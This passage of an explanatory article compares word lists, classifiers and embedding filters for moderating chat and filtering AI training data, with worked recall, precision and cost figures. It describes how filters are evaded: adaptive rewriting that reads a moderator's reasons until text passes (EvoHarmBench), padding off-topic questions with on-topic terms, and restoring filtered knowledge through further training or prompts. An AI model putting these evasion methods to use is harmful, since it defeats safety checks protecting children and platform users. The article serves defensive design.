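A 20-fold reduction would be a big improvement, but Roblox doesn't say how many such messages it missed before or how it counted them. The share missed could have fallen from 40% to 2%, or from 10% to 0.5%. The figure also covers only personal information, which often has a recognisable form, such as a phone number or an account name. Gradual attempts to win a child's trust are harder to recognise. If the specialised models classify an ordinary-looking message as harmless with high confidence, the larger model never checks it.

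The improvement may not extend to every language. *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reports that Roblox can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chats. Word lists have the same problem, since an operator has to collect wordings for each language separately.

Roblox has also started to replace swear words with milder ones, and tells everyone in the chat when it does so. In earlier experiments, in 2025, it gave warnings and time-outs to users who broke the rules, and the filter then caught 5% fewer messages. Users may have behaved better, or they may have learned to avoid the filter. Better behaviour is more likely, because penalties resulting from abuse reports also fell, by 6%, and players would presumably still have reported insults that were respelled to get past the filter.

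### What a word list still catches

Defenders of word lists can accept all of this and still point out that most violators don't try very hard to evade them. Roblox users can see the filter at work every day, yet it still masked something in about one message in 23. AutoMod caught all 50 sensitive phrases that the researchers left unaltered. A list stops this kind of careless text without anyone having to work out what the writer meant.

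Lists are also good at catching repeated text. If one tout posts the same advert 40 times, a moderator who sees it once can list a distinctive phrase from it and block the other 39. The tout can reword the advert, but will have to reword it again each time a moderator lists a phrase from the new version.

A web address, phone number or account name can't be paraphrased, because it works only if the reader gets it exactly. Writers can disguise the characters, but normalisation undoes many of these disguises. A seller can also get a new phone number, though that takes more trouble than changing a word.

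A stronger argument is that an advert is useful only if strangers understand it. If a thousand buyers know that "wristband" means an overpriced ticket, a moderator can find out too, and a tout who uses more obscure wording reaches fewer buyers. This argument works well for code words in public adverts. It is weaker for private conversations, where two people can agree on any wording they like, and it fails for implicit content, because every buyer understands "Make it worth my while" the first time.

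Kaushik and Hasan recommend keeping exact and approximate matching alongside language models, with regularly updated lists of slang and code words. They expect this to catch spelling variants faster than a language model, with less computing power and perhaps more reliably. They didn't test the idea, and it wouldn't help with the conversations that looked harmless line by line. For those, they recommend judging several messages together.

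A list can also help find the people who get past it. The study found that a small group of users sent most of the masked messages. It recommends closer review of users with many hits, perhaps by a slower model that can read longer conversations, or by a person. On the marketplace, a seller who needs 16 attempts to get an advert through leaves 15 hits in the log within a few minutes, and a moderator who sees them can read the 16th message.

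## Combining a word list with classifiers

A classifier can catch some of the reworded text that a word list misses, so many operators run both. If a list catches 40% of violations and a classifier independently catches 80%, flagging text that either one catches finds 88% of violations, while flagging only text that both catch finds 32%.

### Three arrangements

Suppose those are the marketplace's figures, and that the list wrongly flags 0.6% of innocent messages, about the rate of the original five entries, while the classifier wrongly flags 1%. Out of a million messages, 20,000 break the rule and 980,000 don't.

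The operator can let either one flag a message. A violation then gets through only if the list and the classifier both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens to

0.6 × 0.2 = 12%

of violations, so recall is 88%.

The operator can instead use the list as a gate, so that the classifier receives only the messages with a hit. The program then flags those that the classifier also labels as violations. Recall can't exceed the list's 40%, however good the classifier is, because the classifier never receives the other 60% of violations. If the list and the classifier miss violations independently, recall is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%.

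With an override, the classifier judges every message, but the filter also blocks any message that contains one of a few exact strings, such as a known tout's phone number, whatever the classifier decides. If these strings appear in 100 of the 20,000 violations, the classifier alone would have caught about 80 of them, so recall rises only from 80% to 80.1%. But the filter blocks that phone number every time, as long as normalisation undoes any disguise, while the classifier alone would miss it about one time in five.

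| Arrangement | Violations flagged | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 8,000 | 40% | 5,880 | 58% |
| Classifier alone | 16,000 | 80% | 9,800 | 62% |
| Either may flag | 17,600 | 88% | 15,620 | 53% |
| List as a gate | 6,400 | 32% | 60 | 99% |
| Classifier with an override | 16,020 | 80.1% | 9,800 | 62% |

If either the list or the classifier can flag a text, their false alarms nearly add up. The gate's 99% precision assumes that the two rarely make the same false alarm. A buyer's complaint that "some scalper wanted double" could mislead both, because it contains a listed word and is about overpricing. If the classifier also flagged a quarter of the list's false alarms, the gate's precision would be 81%.

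### Why the misses overlap

If the classifier's misses were independent of the list's, the classifier would miss a fifth of the violations that the list catches and a fifth of those that the list misses. In practice, a blunt phrase like "above face value" is easy for both to catch, and a veiled one like "make it worth my while" is harder. Suppose that half of the violations are blunt, half are veiled, and misses are independent within each half.

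| Violations | List | Classifier | Either may flag | List as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 75% | 98% | 99.5% | 73.5% |
| Veiled | 5% | 62% | 63.9% | 3.1% |
| All | 40% | 80% | 81.7% | 38.3% |

The list and the classifier still have recalls of 40% and 80%, but the list now adds only 1.7 points to the classifier's recall instead of 8. If the number of false alarms stays the same, there are about 17 for each extra violation caught, instead of fewer than four.

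The same overlap raises the gate's recall. The recalls of the two arrangements always add up to 120%, the sum of the list's and the classifier's, so overlap raises one by as much as it lowers the other. An operator who doesn't know the overlap can say only that recall is between 80% and 100% if either the list or the classifier may flag text, and between 20% and 40% with a gate.

The operator can measure the overlap by running the list and the classifier on the same messages for a week and reading the ones that only the list flagged. If hardly any of them break the rule, it isn't worth giving the list the same weight as the classifier, though the list may still be useful as an override.

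### What a million messages cost

The costs below are based on three assumptions. Checking a million messages against the list costs $1. The classifier is a small language model that reads 500 tokens (words or parts of words) per message, including its instructions, at $0.20 per million tokens. A moderator paid $12 an hour spends 30 seconds on each flagged message, except those that an override blocks automatically.

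| Arrangement | Computing | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | $1 | $1,390 | $1,390 |
| Classifier alone | $100 | $2,580 | $2,680 |
| Either may flag | $101 | $3,320 | $3,420 |
| List as a gate | $2 | $650 | $650 |
| Classifier with an override | $101 | $2,570 | $2,670 |

The gate passes only 1.4% of messages to the classifier, which cuts the computing bill to about a fortieth of the cost of running the classifier on every message. This saving hardly matters if people review the flags, since their time accounts for nearly all of the cost. It matters a lot when nobody reviews the flags and there are hundreds of millions of texts, as with training data.

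### Filtering training data

In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* described using both classifiers and a "lexicon-based approach" to remove "inappropriate erotic text content" from the model's training data. It didn't give the lexicon's size, the share of documents removed or how OpenAI combined the two methods. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a scorecard of what the company disclosed about GPT-4, still gave the company the point for describing its filter. The *GPT-4o System Card*, for OpenAI's next main model, mentions the company's Moderation API and safety classifiers, but no lexicon. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about such filtering.

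Biderman's team published much more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. As a proxy for that knowledge, they tested the models on harmless exam questions about virology and similar subjects.

The classifier couldn't catch harmful documents that the word list missed, so the team built the list for high recall. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the unwanted subjects, then judged each term again in isolation. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection of biology papers came from these papers. The list had 6,178 terms, some as broad as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". Documents containing two or more of these terms went to the classifier, which the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents.

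On test documents, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58% or 44%, depending on the test set. The marketplace could never get such a recall, because touts choose their words to avoid the filter, while research papers repeat the technical terms. But the list had already flagged the web pages in the test set, so the test couldn't show which web pages it misses.

The list alone flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents for the main phase of training, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the 89 million for the final phase. The list and classifier together removed 4.96% of the final-phase documents with the classifier set to be very strict, but only 0.94% of the main-phase documents at a more ordinary setting. If 0.94% is closer to the true share of unwanted text, the list's precision on the web is about 11%, far below its precision on the test documents.

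O'Brien and colleagues then trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on each version of the data. Guessing would score about 25% on each test.

| Main phase | Final phase | Unwanted knowledge, multiple choice | Unwanted knowledge, options not shown | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| List alone | List alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| List alone | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
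| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

All three filters cut the model's above-chance score on multiple-choice questions by 40% to 50%, and removed nearly all of it when the model couldn't see the options. The classifier returned millions of harmless documents to the training data, but this raised the general knowledge score by less than two points. Each row gives results for a single model, so a difference that small could be luck.

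The team also tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But a filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering the training data doesn't replace checks on prompts and answers.

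The researchers estimate that the most computationally demanding filter used 0.83% of the arithmetic operations needed for training. That percentage understates the processor time, because filtering used 80 graphics processors for a day and a half, or about 2,900 processor-hours, while training a model took about 15,600. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, filtering cost about $12 per million documents. Sending every document to the classifier would have cost roughly $130 per million, if the classifier accounted for most of the filtering time.

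### Anthropic's comparison of methods

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that used the least compute scored each document by how densely it contained names from a list associated with such weapons. One of the methods that used the most gave written instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model. On synthetic test documents, Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples had 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. Running Sonnet on all the data would have taken too much compute, so the team used the small model and tried adding other methods to it.

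Letting either the list or the small model flag a document brought no consistent benefit. Chen and colleagues suspect that the small model already caught much of the text containing the listed names, which would be the same overlap as in the marketplace's blunt messages. Adding Sonnet as a second step was worse, and models trained after this filtering did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained with no filter. The method that scored best on synthetic documents therefore failed on real ones, perhaps because the two kinds of document differ too much.

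The team chose the small model alone. Filtering with it reduced the score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the score above chance fell by a third. Scores on ordinary subjects didn't fall significantly. Anthropic didn't publish the length of its list or the share of data that the filter removed.

### Successors in 2026

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, so removing them removes the fact, while a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that a model trained on data filtered for toxic text didn't consistently resist attempts to undo its training.

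Newer filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, for a model with 1.8 billion parameters and medicine as the unwanted subject, learning the subject would take 7,000 times as much computing after this kind of filtering. The effect was greater in larger models. A token filter that uses a classifier can delete a word in one passage and keep it in another, which a plain list can't do.

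In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) train a model on filtered data and add steps, between the ordinary training steps, that make it worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training text to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. If an operator used a word list to choose the text for those extra steps, a false alarm would presumably do more damage than usual, because the model would unlearn a harmless page instead of just not seeing it.

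Developers of biological models also filter their data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. The paper's own experiments measure how much computing protein models of different sizes need to regain abilities lost through such filtering.

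### Classifiers and repeated rewriting

Classifiers may not solve the problem of paraphrase, though people often recommend them for it because they don't depend on any particular word. In the Twitch audit, AutoMod missed most implicit hate even though it uses machine learning. Larger language models do better on a single test, but a sender can use adaptive rewriting, changing the message after each refusal while keeping its meaning, until a version gets through.

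In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured this with 5,002 Chinese texts, including adverts, gambling offers, abuse and pornography. The texts had passed moderation on real platforms before users reported them. The researchers first had seven leading language models moderate the original texts, then had another language model rewrite them over 12 rounds. A rewritten text counted as missed only if an automatic check found that its harmful meaning was still recognisable.

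| Moderator | Missed in original wording | Missed after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average of all seven | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The models would probably miss far fewer violations in ordinary traffic, since every text in the set had already got past a platform's filters. They caught 62% of these texts on the first attempt, but most of that advantage over the filters disappears when senders can keep trying. Senders' success rate rose fastest in the early rounds, so an operator can't count on them giving up before they succeed.

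The 80% figure also depends on the test's conditions. The rewriting model had access to the moderator's reasons for each decision, which many platforms don't reveal. Against Gemini, a weaker rewriting model succeeded with 39.9% of the texts, compared with 73.0% for the stronger one. The test included no harmless messages, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

Jian and colleagues found that training on past moderation decisions helped little. They trained three small models on 5,000 labelled texts from a real platform. After 12 rounds, one model's miss rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, and the other two did not improve.

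A second classifier can help, but its misses overlap with those of the first. Claude missed 50.3% of 1,000 texts rewritten to get past GPT-5.5, compared with 73.2% when the rewriting targeted Claude itself and 36.2% with the original wording.

### Embedding filters

An embedding filter takes less compute than a large language model. Earlier embeddings assigned similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. A model can do the same for whole questions, and the filter then compares each new question's numbers with those of example questions.

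Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, tested this for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. They wanted to reject off-topic questions before they reached an expensive model. One filter averaged the embeddings of 86 permitted questions and rejected any question too far from that average. The other, a classifier, learned a dividing line between those 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones.

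The researchers then added between one and five export-control terms to each off-topic question. With the best of five embedding models, the averaging filter rejected at least 98.5% of these questions, however many terms were added. It did far worse with the other four models. With one of them, it rejected 55% of questions with one added term and 9% with five, on the larger test set of 336 questions. The classifier's rejection rate also fell, from 98% to 51% even with the best embedding model.

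Rzepka and colleagues attribute the good result to added terms pushing a question away from the average of the permitted questions. This can't be true of embeddings in general, because the same terms made the filter fail with most of the models. The best model also took about ten times as long to run as one of the small ones.

The study didn't measure how many legitimate questions the filters reject, because all 86 permitted questions went into building the filters and every test question was off-topic. The filters might also reject a genuine question with several technical terms. The study tested added words but not paraphrase. Embeddings may well recognise a reworded question, but an operator would have to test this with the embedding model in use, and on harmless questions as well.

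### Choosing an arrangement

Whether a word list is useful can depend on the subject. Students, doctors and journalists discussing nuclear technology use many of the same words as someone with bad intentions, so a list would have trouble separating harmless conversations from harmful ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that a classifier caught almost 95% of the harmful conversations in a synthetic test set and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real conversations may be harder to classify, as they were for Sonnet in the training-data experiment, and even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 1,000 of every million harmless conversations.

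The arrangement also determines how much damage a bad overlay can do. Suppose an overlay replaces the marketplace's list by mistake, leaving it with a recall of 5%, and that misses are independent. The gate's recall falls from 32% to 4%, because the list passes almost nothing to the classifier. If either the list or the classifier can flag text on its own, recall falls only from 88% to 81%. An exception is more dangerous if the program lets it cancel the classifier's decision, because violations can then be missed under any arrangement. What an overlay is allowed to change should therefore depend on what the list controls.

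| Kind of content | Arrangement | What a runtime overlay may do |
|---|---|---|
| Known phone numbers, web addresses and repeated adverts | List alone, or as an override for a classifier | Add exact strings at once, with an expiry date, but not remove protected entries |
| Words with innocent uses, such as "scalp" and "wristband" | List as a gate, then a classifier | Add entries, up to a limit on how many messages reach the classifier, but not remove entries or replace the list |
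| Technical subjects in training data | List built for recall as a gate, then a classifier | Nothing during a filtering run, since any change creates a different dataset |
| Rules that people break both bluntly and in veiled terms, such as overpricing | Either may flag | Add entries that send messages to review, but no exceptions that cancel the classifier's flags |
| Material where a single miss does grave harm | Either may flag, and a person checks | Add entries, but not remove any, add exceptions or relax the classifier's threshold |
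| Implicit content, and meaning spread over several messages | Classifier alone, reading the messages together | Nothing, because the list has no part in the decision |
| Subjects where harmless and harmful texts share a vocabulary | Classifier alone | Nothing, and changes to the classifier's threshold or instructions need a tested release |
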